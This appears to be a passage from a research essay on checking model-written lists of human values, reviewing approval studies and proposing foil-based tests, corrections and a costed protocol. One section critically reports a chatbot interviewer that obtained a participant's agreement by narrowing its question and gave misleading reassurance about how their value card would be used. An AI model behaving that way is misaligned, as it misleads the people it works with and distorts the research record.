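CoVal-core provides more direct evidence that prediction is a weak test of coverage. Reducing the list from about 15 criteria to four hardly changed its agreement with the crowd. Only some of the dropped criteria were duplicates. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to explain the relevant Islamic context, and another was to leave out religious commentary unless the user requested it. CoVal-core contains neither. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

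OpenAI also used the survey to propose changes to its Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant, which it lists as a limitation.

### Confirming a statement of one's own values

Showing people a summary is a direct way to find out whether it reflects what they meant. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, had GPT-4 interview 500 Americans, who were representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Participants chose one of three questions someone might ask a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion, and said what the answer should take into account. GPT-4 then asked about choices they had made and what they had paid attention to.

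It wrote a "values card" from the conversation, with a title, a one-sentence summary and a short list of things to attend to. One card, "Igniting Curiosity", lists signs of genuine curiosity and opportunities to guide people towards their passions. Participants could ask for changes before accepting their card, and 97% ended up with a card. The researchers used a model to merge similar cards, leaving 85 distinct values.

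In follow-up questions, 89.1% of participants said they felt well represented by the process, and 95% said their merged cards represented them well.

These figures deserve more weight than approval of a list about someone else's situation, because people know a lot about their own values. Each card was also based on what the participant had said, unlike the identical descriptions in Forer's experiment. But the follow-up questions invited agreement after a friendly interview that typically took about 15 minutes, and nobody received a deliberately wrong card. We don't know how many people would have accepted a stranger's card, so it's hard to say how much the 95% shows about the merging.

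The researchers had a comparison group for some questions. They ran two surveys of 300 people on Polis, a platform where people vote on short comments written by others. Participants in the interview study gave higher ratings than the Polis participants on all the relevant questions, including whether their contributions expressed what they cared about. A general habit of saying yes would raise the ratings in both groups, so it doesn't explain the difference. But people may be more polite about a process that gave them personal attention.

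#### An objection that did not change the card

A participant could object to a card and still count as having accepted it. In one published conversation, a participant who opposed abortion on religious grounds received a card called "Religious Adherence", which said that ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. The participant agreed, but only for Christians, explaining that encouraging people in other faiths would violate their own.

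The chatbot replied that the card would not guide conversations with all users and asked whether the participant was satisfied with it as it stood. The participant answered "No." The chatbot then asked whether the card was accurate for the participant's own conversations with ChatGPT. The participant answered "Yes but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked them for submitting their value. The transcript contains no revised card.

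The participant wasn't saying yes to everything, and the interview let them explain their objection. But the chatbot got agreement by narrowing the question, and the card left out the condition that mattered most to the participant. The chatbot's reassurance was also misleading, because the study was collecting values to guide a model that many people would use. This one conversation doesn't show how often such exchanges occurred.

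#### Cards from other scenarios

Klingefjord and colleagues also ran something close to a foil test, though they designed it for another purpose. They showed each participant a mix of cards from the scenario the participant had chosen and from the other two, and asked which would be wise to apply in the chosen scenario. Participants selected 38.2% of the cards from the chosen scenario and 38.3% of the cards from the other two.

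Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values apply beyond the situations in which people expressed them. They may be right, since a card about listening carefully could suit a conversation about either abortion or parenting. But it also means that people's selection of a card was no evidence that someone had written it for that scenario. A value list is meant for one situation, so this would be a weakness there.

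Participants left more than 60% of the cards unselected, so they weren't approving everything, but they may have picked values they liked in general. The researchers had also favoured cards similar to the participant's own, which probably made cards from different scenarios more alike. A clearer test would have included cards that other people had already judged unsuitable.

#### Judging which value is wiser

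The cards became a "moral graph", a network in which an arrow from one value to another means that most participants who judged the pair thought the second was wiser. GPT-4 wrote stories about a person who moved from one value to the other, and participants answered "yes", "no" or "not sure" to whether the person had become wiser.

This part of the study was more vulnerable to acquiescence. Klingefjord and colleagues had instructed GPT-4 to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants judged a persuasive story with "yes" as the expected answer. They might approve of a story about a parent who moves from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity, but they might also approve of a good story about the opposite change.

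The final graph contained only one small loop in which the arrows led back to where they started. Klingefjord and colleagues describe the graph as coherent and report that 89% of participants thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. But people compared the values with the stories, so part of the coherence could come from GPT-4's judgments about which values are wiser. Coherence would be good evidence of shared judgment if people had compared the values without the stories. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story could sway people in either direction.

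### Checking values that a model found in text

Sometimes the task is to identify the values in an existing text. In *Values in the Wild* (2025), Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic used the company's Claude models to analyse 308,210 conversations between people and Claude. They found 3,307 distinct values in Claude's answers, such as transparency, historical accuracy and healthy boundaries.

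To protect users' privacy, nobody read those conversations. Six reviewers checked the method on 80 other conversations that users had submitted as feedback. They were asked to think of the values they would have listed, then check that the model's list covered them well and that its reasoning did not infer too much or too little. The lists matched the reviewers' judgment in 98.8% of cases for Claude's values and 93.8% for the values users expressed.

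This question is better than asking whether a list looks reasonable. Thinking of values first gives reviewers something to compare the list with, and the instruction covers both missing and unjustified values. But the reviewers didn't have to write down their own values before seeing the model's, so there is no record of what they would have listed. A reviewer who had thought of "honesty" could easily decide that the model's "transparency" was close enough.

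The 98.8% figure means that reviewers rejected the model's output in one of 80 conversations. That could reflect excellent lists or lenient reviewers. Huang and colleagues used no foils, and they say they did not test whether different reviewers would reach the same conclusions.

Some values could also be hard to reject because they fit so many conversations. The most common values overall were helpfulness, which appeared in 23.4% of conversations, and professionalism, in 22.9%. In one published example, a user asks for a shorter product title, and the model lists helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence, which would suit nearly any competent editing. In another, a user asks for proof that Islam forbids currency trading, and the list includes religious respect and deference to expertise. A reviewer could reject those two values much more easily if the model listed them for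 the product title request.

Reviewers agreed less often when the model had to choose one of seven descriptions of how Claude responded to a user's values, from strong support to strong resistance. They accepted 90% of these choices and found it especially hard to tell mild support from strong support. This is some evidence that they were willing to disagree when a label was more precise.

Huang and colleagues also found evidence that doesn't depend on the reviewers. The values varied with the task. For example, historical accuracy appeared far more often than expected when people asked about controversial historical events. A model that gave every conversation the same broad labels could not have produced this pattern. But a model might list historical accuracy just because the conversation is about history, whether or not Claude's answer displayed it.

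#### Choosing a value without seeing the model's answer

Reviewers can't defer to a model's label if they don't see it. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 short Russian texts to which two language models had assigned matching labels. The labels came from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include security, tradition and achievement. Twelve annotators read the texts without seeing these labels, with two independently choosing the most prominent value in each text.

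The result depends on how one counts the matches:

- At least one of the two annotators chose the models' label for 95.0% of texts.
- Individual annotators chose it 78.1% of the time.
- Both annotators chose it for 61.1% of texts.

These figures all describe the same judgments. As with ValuePrism's unanimity rate, the other two can be calculated almost exactly from the individual rate by assuming that the annotators' mismatches are unrelated. Under that assumption, at least one annotator would match for 95.2% of texts and both would for 61.0%.

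The design gives good evidence that most of the labels were defensible. Guessing would match the models only 10% of the time. The two annotators agreed with each other on 62.4% of texts, so they jointly preferred a different label for only about 13 of the 1,000. Most of the disagreement seems to come from texts that express several related values.

However, the texts were unusually clear examples. The two models had agreed on only about a third of the texts they both labelled, and Chetvergov and colleagues kept the highest-scoring 100 for each value. Annotators also had to choose one of the ten values, even if they thought a text expressed none of them. One of the models could answer that a text expressed none, and did so for 12% to 31% of the candidate texts, depending on the value.

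### Comparing labels with the values people hold

People can agree that a text expresses a value and still be wrong about who would endorse it. Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Value Portrait* without asking anyone to approve a label. GPT-4o wrote five answers to each of 104 questions, taken from sources such as chatbot conversations and an advice column. Participants rated how similar each answer was to their own thoughts, on a six-point scale from "Not like me at all" to "Very much like me". They also completed a standard questionnaire on Schwartz's ten values.

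Han and colleagues then calculated the correlation between the two. An answer counted as an expression of tradition if people who scored high on tradition tended to find it similar to their own thoughts and people who scored low did not. 681 people took part, and about 46 rated each answer.

The researchers had first asked GPT-4o to write answers that each expressed a particular value. Only 11.25% of these answers had the intended correlation. They also tested samples from two existing datasets: ValueNet, which people had labelled, and FULCRA, which a language model had labelled. The labels matched the correlations for 5% of the ValueNet texts and 10% of the FULCRA texts. Han and colleagues conclude that the labels that didn't match probably reflect the annotators' biases and stereotypes.

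That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A text can clearly express tradition without appealing especially to traditional people, perhaps because nearly everyone agrees with it or because it makes the case badly. The test is also strict for a sample of 46. Han and colleagues required a correlation above 0.3, and an answer whose true correlation was exactly 0.3 would pass only about half the time.

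Correlations can also meet the criteria by chance. Han and colleagues had 520 answers and ten values, which gave 5,200 correlations to test. If none were real, up to 260 would still be significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. They found 549 that met their criteria, so a substantial share could be accidental.

Yes-saying can also distort these correlations, as it can correlations between two agree/disagree scales. Subtracting each person's average rating from their scores reduces this distortion. Han and colleagues made a similar adjustment when they used the answers to measure language models' values.

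Even with these weaknesses, the low match rates show that recognising a value in a text is different from predicting who will agree with it. An approval study in which people judge whether a label seems right measures only recognition. *Value Portrait* doesn't measure whether a value is relevant to a situation, so it could not replace checking a value list.

### How the designs compare

The table compares each project's main check with the ValuePrism quality study. An outside criterion is something other than people's judgments of the list or label itself.

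| Project | Question asked | Chance to reject | Chance to add | Foils used | Outside criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValuePrism | Is this item relevant, sensible and reasonable? | Yes or no | Optional box | None | None in this study |
| CoVal | How strongly should an answer do or avoid this? | Negative rating | Optional written criteria | None, though some criteria conflict | Rankings of new answers |
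| Moral graph | Does this card reflect what you value? | Could object or request changes | Through the interview | None planned; cards from other scenarios came close | None |
| *Values in the Wild* | Does the list cover the values you would have named, with sound reasoning? | Could disagree | Thought of values first, with no record | None | None |
| *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* | Which of ten values is most prominent? | Could choose another value, but not "none" | No | Nine alternative labels | None |
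| *Value Portrait* | How similar is this answer to your own thoughts? | Low rating | No | None | Scores on a values questionnaire |

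## Test designs that separate agreement from yes-saying

Most ways of testing whether a yes reflects agreement come from survey research, and researchers have recently begun applying them to data labelling, the wider task of having people attach labels or verdicts to data. Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, points out that a labelling task closely resembles a web survey, since both show people something and give them a fixed set of answers. Labels, like survey answers, depend on the layout. When people labelled hate speech, their answers changed depending on whether the questions appeared on one screen or two. They also became slightly less likely to call a statement hateful or offensive as the task went on.

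Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, divide the error in a label into three parts:

error = difficulty of the item + stable tendency of the rater + momentary noise.

A tired rater's slip is momentary noise, a habit of saying yes is a stable tendency of the rater, and an explanation that misleads everyone is a problem with the item. Chew and colleagues also ask whether a task has one true answer for all raters or a different one for each. Researchers testing a value list have to settle this first, because a foil works only if they can say it doesn't belong on the list, regardless of who is rating it.

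### Foils from other situations

The most direct test is to add foils, items that don't belong, to the list and measure the share that raters approve. That share estimates f, the chance that a rater approves a foil. The internship experiment included one foil, its bogus objective, but a single foil can't give a reliable rate.

ValuePrism already contains many possible foils. To train Kaleido to judge relevance, Sorensen and colleagues paired situations with values, rights and duties that GPT-4 had written for other situations. About half of the 437,000 pairs in the relevance data were made this way. Showing raters a few hundred of them alongside the genuine items would have given an estimate of f at little extra cost.

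Topic models are programs that sort the vocabulary of a document collection into themes. Researchers who study them have long used foils in a test called word intrusion. In *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026) showed people the four leading words of a theme and one intruder. They chose intruders that ranked low in that theme but high in another, and matched them in frequency to the real words so that people couldn't spot them by their rarity. They also included some very easy tasks to check that people were paying attention.

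The same rules apply to value lists. A good foil is a value that the model often lists elsewhere, written in the same style as the genuine items and taken from a similar situation. In the case of lying to a friend, economic well-being is a useful attention check, but it is too easy to reject to give a realistic f. In Beck and colleagues' study, people checking emissions figures missed far more errors about the rules than spelling errors, so the choice of foils can greatly change the result.

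Some values borrowed from another situation will also fit the one being rated. If "respect" is borrowed, a rater who approves it for the lie to a friend may be right. *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (2026) shows how common this can be when foils are made automatically. The researchers altered image captions to make them false, but a model that checked 1,000 of them classified 24.6% as accidentally true. That figure is rough because the model agreed with human checkers only 56% of the time on some kinds of caption. For their evaluation, the researchers inspected the foils by hand and removed any that were correct or ambiguous.

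If a share b of the foils really belong, the estimated share of model-written items that belong will be

(q − b) / (1 − b)

instead of q. With b at 25%, a list whose true figure is 88% appears to score about 84%, so bad foils make a list look worse than it is. Screening carries the opposite risk. If researchers discard every foil that anybody could defend, only the easy ones remain, f comes out too low and the list looks better than it is. They can show how much this matters by publishing the result with and without the disputed foils.

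Another way to make a foil is to keep the item and change the situation. Sorensen and colleagues use the example "Leticia kisses Marco" to show that Kaleido's scores respond to context. Health isn't usually relevant to a kiss, but it becomes relevant when Marco is sick. Researchers could try the same comparison on raters, with one group judging "health" for the ordinary kiss and another judging it for the kiss with a sick Marco. The item is identical, so a difference in approval must come from the situation. However, few items allow such a clean comparison, and someone could still argue that health is relevant to any kiss.

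### Correcting the approval rate

Once researchers have estimated f, they can correct the approval rate A with the formula from epidemiology:

q = (A − f) / (s − f).

A would equal f if none of the items belonged and s if all of them did, where s is the chance that a rater approves an item that belongs. The formula measures how far A lies along the range from f to s.

To estimate s, researchers need items that belong but did not come from the model. They can have independent people write lists for the same situations and put those items on the same form. Items that at least two people wrote separately are the safest choice, but they may also be the most obvious. Raters would then approve them more readily than ordinary items that belong, making the estimate of s too high and the estimate of q too low.

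Suppose raters approve 97% of the model's items and 98% of the items that independent people wrote. The table shows how the estimate of q depends on the foils, and how much it changes if f or s is wrong by one percentage point.

| Approval of foils (f) | Estimated share that belongs (q) | If f is one point lower / higher | If s is one point lower / higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 97% | 97% / 97% | 100% / 95% |
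| 90% | 88% | 89% / 86% | 100% / 78% |
| 96% | 50% | 67% / 0% | 100% / 33% |

When raters approve 60% of foils, the approval rate is close to the truth despite their leniency. When they approve 96%, the table's estimate of 50% is almost meaningless, because an unavoidable sampling error of one point in f can move it to 67% or to zero.

Errors in s are just as damaging, and researchers who concentrate on foils could easily overlook them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives the approximate variance of the corrected figure, which in these symbols is

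variance of q = [A(1 − A)/n + (1 − q)² f(1 − f)/m + q² s(1 − s)/k] / (s − f)².

Here n is the number of judgments on the model's items, m the number on foils and k the number on items that people wrote. If most of the model's items belong, (1 − q)² is close to 0 and q² is close to 1, so uncertainty about s matters much more than uncertainty about f. In the row with 90% foil approval, the most efficient split is about three judgments on human-written items for each judgment on a foil. Researchers don't know the rates in advance, so the paper recommends a small pilot with about ten items of each kind before choosing the split.

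All three rates should come from the same raters using the same form. Foils may make raters more alert, so it would be a mistake to combine f from a study with foils and an approval rate from an earlier study without them.

Researchers also can't safely apply raters' error rates from one model's lists to another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* tested this shortcut on AI judges that graded two models' answers. On biology questions, the judges were much better at telling right from wrong answers for one model than for the other. Applying one set of error rates to both models led to the confident but false conclusion that the better model was worse. The same problem could occur with value lists if raters find one model's wording more persuasive.

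### How many foil judgments are enough

For a 95% confidence interval, the number of independent foil judgments needed is about

1.96² × f(1 − f) / margin².

Estimating the foil approval rate f to within 5 percentage points takes about 140 judgments if raters approve 90% of foils, and about 385 if they approve 50%. Since f is unknown before the study, 385 is the safer number to plan for. But a 5-point margin may be too wide when foil approval is high. In the example with 90% foil approval, f could be anywhere from 85% to 95%, so q could be anywhere from 92% (if f is 85%) to 67% (if f is 95%).

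These numbers assume that every judgment is independent. Twenty judgments by one habitual yes-sayer contain less information than one judgment from each of 20 people, because the same tendency affects them all. Judgments of the same foil also overlap, since some foils are harder to reject than others. Survey researchers allow for this with a *design effect*, the factor by which they have to increase the sample:

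design effect = 1 + (a − 1)r + (b − 1)t.

In this formula, a is the number of foils each rater judges and b is the number of raters who judge each foil. The correlation between judgments by the same rater is r, and the correlation between judgments of the same foil is t. When r is 0.1 and each foil has only one rater, judging 20 foils per rater gives a design effect of 2.9, so the study needs about 1,100 judgments instead of 385. If each rater judges four foils, the design effect falls to 1.3 and about 500 judgments are enough. Beck and colleagues allowed for a design effect of 1.25 when they planned their experiment.

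It is therefore better to show a few foils to each of many people than many foils to a few people. The foils also need to vary, because 385 people judging the same one would show only how acceptable that foil is.

### The same item with its valence reversed

When random halves of the raters see opposite valence labels for the same item, researchers can score the test by calculating

excess = approval of "opposes" + approval of "supports" − 100%.

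As with opposite survey statements, an excess of 25 points would suggest that at least a quarter of people would accept either label. According to *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), the survey researcher Jon Krosnick put the usual size of acquiescence at around 10%. A much larger excess would suggest another cause, such as persuasive explanations or a value that really fits both labels. Including a "both" option on each form helps identify such values.

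If the excess is negative because hardly anyone accepts either label for economic well-being in the case of the lie to a friend, raters are probably rejecting the value itself. But a positive excess isn't evidence that a value belongs on the list, because a yes-sayer will accept both labels even for an irrelevant value.

Reversed wording confuses some people, especially when it contains "not". Pairing "supports" with "opposes" avoids this problem because neither statement needs a negative. Relevance questions are harder to reverse cleanly. Researchers could compare "honesty matters here" with "honesty can be left out here", but some people will read the second as permission to lie. Asking people in a pilot to explain the statement in their own words would show how many misread it.

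### Lists that people write first

Survey researchers use the term *dependent verification* for checking an answer while looking at it. Beck and colleagues applied this idea to AI suggestions and note that agreement between annotators may overstate the quality of their work if they have all seen the same suggestions. If people write down their own considerations before seeing the model's list, the list cannot influence what they write.

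Randomising the order is a good way to measure how the model's list influences participants. Half would write their considerations before seeing the list, and the other half would see it first and then write anything it lacked. If the first group named missing considerations much more often, seeing the list first probably kept the others from thinking of them. After reading the list, the first group would also say which of their own items they still stood by. An item that someone thought of unaided and kept after comparison is much better evidence of a gap than an answer such as "Yes" in a box.

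This order also removes the incentive to approve the model's list just to save effort. Everyone writes their own list before judging the model's, so finding a gap adds little work.

Unaided lists are incomplete, so leaving a value out doesn't mean rejecting it. Writing their own list first may make people too attached to their own items, or too quick to treat a vague item on the model's list as a match. Researchers also need to check for pasted text and unnatural typing, in case participants have a chatbot write their list.

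### Matching independent lists in both directions

The people who write the lists need not judge the model's list at all. Researchers can collect lists from one group and have others match them to the model's. Suppose that five people produce 12 distinct considerations between them, the model lists seven, and five appear in both. The match gives two figures:

- share of the human items that the model has: 5/12, or 42%
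- share of the model's items that people also wrote: 5/7, or 71%.

If the items people wrote themselves belong on the list, the 42% estimates coverage and the 71% is a minimum estimate of correctness. The two model items that nobody wrote may still be good, so raters should judge them alongside foils.

The coverage figure is likely to be too high. People and models both tend to think of obvious considerations, and the calculation leaves out any that neither mentions. If half of people would think of an item, five writers will all miss it only about 3% of the time, but if a tenth would, they will all miss it 59% of the time. Using more writers, or writers with different backgrounds, reduces this error. Irrelevant items in the human lists lower the figure, because the model loses credit for omitting them.

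Matching items requires judgment. One person may treat "trust" and "honesty" as the same value while another counts them separately, and a generous matcher could pair "well-being" with almost anything. At least two people should therefore match the items independently, without knowing which list is the model's. Researchers can apply both a strict rule, under which items must express the same concern, and a loose one, under which a broad item can match a narrower one. A large difference between the results would mean that the model's list covers the right areas but lacks detail.

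A language model used to do the matching can have answering habits of its own, such as favouring whichever option comes first. *Architectural Vulnerability and Reliability Challenges in AI Text Annotation* (2025) recommends survey methods for detecting or reducing these habits: shuffling the answer options, shuffling the order of the tasks, and asking a reversed version of the same question. A model that answers yes to both "do these items express the same concern?" and "do these items express different concerns?" is not a reliable matcher.

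### Planted omissions

To estimate how often raters notice gaps, researchers can remove an important item from a list and count how often raters report that it is missing. For example, if a list of values relevant to lying to a friend doesn't include honesty or anything similar, a careful rater should object.

Experiments on peer review suggest that many reviewers would miss it. *Keep calm and carry on* describes a study in which researchers put nine major errors into each of three medical papers, then sent the papers to more than 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*. Between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper and found an average of 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine errors. Nearly a quarter of reviewers found one or none, according to *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*.

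Not all of those errors were omissions, but reviewers also have trouble spotting omissions. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* cites research in which peer reviewers of randomised trial reports missed more omissions than they found. These reviewers were experts and had published standards to consult, whereas raters of value lists have no such standards.

The result depends on which items researchers remove, just as it depends on which foil they choose. If they remove only items that the model wrote, they test considerations that come easily to models and probably to people. The model's real omissions may be harder to notice. A fairer test also adds items that several people wrote independently but the model missed, then removes them from some copies of the list. Raters should also review some lists with no planted omission, because people who report a gap in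 every list would otherwise appear to catch all the planted ones.

Suppose raters notice 20% of the planted omissions and correctly report some other gap in 4% of lists. If the other gaps are about as noticeable as the planted ones, around 20% of lists have one. If the other gaps are harder to notice, the share is higher.

### Ranking and forced choice

Forced choice makes yes-saying impossible because there is nothing to say yes to. Raters see the situation with four of the model's items and one foil, and pick the item that bears on it least. Someone who guesses will choose the foil 20% of the time, so researchers can correct for guessing:

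share who recognise the foil = (share who choose it − 0.20) / 0.80.

If 68% of raters choose the foil, about 60% recognised it and the rest guessed, some of them correctly. If the same raters had approved 90% of foils on a yes-or-no form, the problem would be the form or the standard for approval rather than their ability to tell the items apart.

*Automatic Evaluation of Local Topic Quality* (2019) used forced choice because asking people directly whether a topic label is good can lead to poor agreement. People saw a passage with one word underlined and chose the topic that suited the word best. The five options were the model's choice, three other topics from the same document and one random topic. Value researchers could similarly show people a situation and offer one of the model's items for it, three items from closely related situations and one from an unrelated situation. Choosing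 among these is harder than spotting an obvious intruder and would show whether the model's item suits the situation better than close alternatives.

People can sometimes find the intruder just because the other items are so alike. If the model's four items are honesty, truthfulness, integrity and trust, anyone can pick out "privacy" without reading the situation. Researchers can check for this by asking another group to find the intruder without seeing the situation. If that group does just as well, the test is measuring how alike the items are. Prouteau and colleagues also warn that, in specialised subjects, researchers have to consider how close in meaning the intruder is to the other words.

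If more than one item seemed out of place, *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021) told participants to choose the one that was most out of place. When a rater of a value list chooses one of the model's items over the foil, that is evidence against the item, particularly if several raters do it.

A full ranking can include foils in the same way, which gives it a point of comparison it would otherwise lack. If most raters rank "respect" below an item known not to belong on the list, the case for keeping "respect" is weak.

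### Hiding the source and the explanation

Researchers can find out whether raters are deferring to the model by hiding the source from a random half of them. Hiding the source may have little effect. In a study by Schroeder and colleagues, telling annotators that suggestions came from AI did not notably change how helpful they found them. Raters may also guess the source from the style, so human-written items and foils should go through the same editing as the model's.

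Explanations probably matter more, as they did in the video-call experiment on moral dilemmas. But if raters approve fewer items when explanations are hidden, they may no longer understand how a relevant item relates to the situation.

Including foils helps tell these possibilities apart. Suppose that without explanations, raters approve 90% of the items that belong and 30% of the foils. If explanations raise these figures to 97% and 32%, they are helping people recognise good items. If the figures rise to 97% and 75% instead, the explanations are mostly making people approve more of everything, and the gap between good items and foils shrinks from 60 points to 22. For a fair comparison, the same model must write an explanation for every foil, arguing for its relevance as well as it can.

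### Predicting later judgments

Researchers can also check a list against the judgments of people who never see it, as the CoVal team did with rankings of answers. For a value list, they could ask new participants whether the action is acceptable and why, then count how many of their reasons appear on the list.

A comparison list makes the result easier to interpret. If the model's list for the lie to a friend contains 70% of the reasons people give about the lie, and its list for forgetting a friend's birthday contains 65% of the same reasons, the values it listed for the lie are mostly ones that suit any friendship. If the second figure is 20%, those values suit the lie in particular.

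People don't mention every reason they have, and they may leave out one that seems too obvious. They can also give bad reasons. This test therefore measures how well a list anticipates what people will say. That is important if the list is meant to represent their values, but it is weaker evidence of what they ought to consider.

### A protocol for 1,000 items

The following plan is for 1,000 model-written items covering about 140 situations. It combines the tests that give the most information for their cost. The sizes are approximate, and some may need to change after a pilot.

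1. **Define what it means to belong.** For example, an item might belong if a thoughtful person deciding what to do in that situation should give it some weight. Publish this definition, the matching rules and the planned analysis before collecting any data.

2. **Collect 700 independent lists.** Have 140 people each write lists for five situations, so that every situation has five lists. After the first attempt, tell them that people usually miss many of the considerations they care about, and ask them to add more.

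3. **Match the lists in both directions.** Two people who don't know the source of each list apply the strict and loose rules separately, and a third settles disagreements. Select 600 items that at least two people wrote independently, whether or not the model also listed them.

4. **Prepare 400 foils.** Draw about 550 items from similar situations and have three people who will not be raters check them against the definition. If a quarter turn out to belong, just over 400 will remain. Keep a record of the ones removed.

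5. **Have 300 raters judge 20 items each.** Mix the three kinds of item in random order, show neither source nor explanation, and tell raters that some items belong and others don't. Three people judge each item, and nobody sees two versions of the same one.

| Kind of item | Items | Judgments | Items per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the model | 1,000 | 3,000 | 10 |
| Written independently by people | 600 | 1,800 | 6 |
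| Foils | 400 | 1,200 | 4 |

6. **Test explanations and valence with new raters.** Have 100 people judge ten model-written items and ten foils each, with an explanation for every one. Have another 100 judge 20 valence labels each, drawn from 200 items, with half the judgments on reversed labels.

7. **Plant 300 omissions.** Have 100 more people review six lists each, of which three lack an item that several of the independent writers considered important. Everyone has to name any missing consideration, so "Yes" doesn't count as an answer.

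8. **Calculate q and its margin of error.** The variance formula treats the three approval rates as independent, but here the same raters supply all of them. It is safer to recalculate q many times from random resamples of the raters and items, a method called the bootstrap.

The plan would take about 265 hours, or $5,300 at $20 an hour, assuming 30 seconds per judgment, five minutes to write each list, three minutes to review a whole list and 80 hours for all the matching. The ValuePrism quality study cost slightly less and covered about 21 times as many items, so a team with a large dataset would apply the plan to a random sample.

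The precision of the estimate of q depends mostly on how well raters reject foils. Suppose raters approve 97% of the model's items and 98% of the human-written ones, with correlations of 0.1 within raters and 0.2 within items. The formula then gives a margin for q of about 3 points if raters approve 60% of foils, 16 points if they approve 90%, and 63 points if they approve 96%. Reducing the margin from 16 points to 5 would take about ten times as many judgments. Using a stricter question or a forced choice instead would take less effort.

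The published results should include:

- the exact question and instructions, with the approval rate for the model's items
- the approval rates for human-written items and for foils, with separate figures for easy, difficult and disputed foils
- the corrected share of items that belong, with its confidence interval
- coverage under the strict and loose matching rules, and the number of people who wrote lists for each situation
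- the share of planted omissions that raters noticed, and how often they reported gaps in the other lists
- the excess approval of reversed valence labels
- approval of the model's items and of foils, with and without explanations
- every individual vote, with an anonymous number for each rater, so that other researchers can repeat the calculations under different assumptions.
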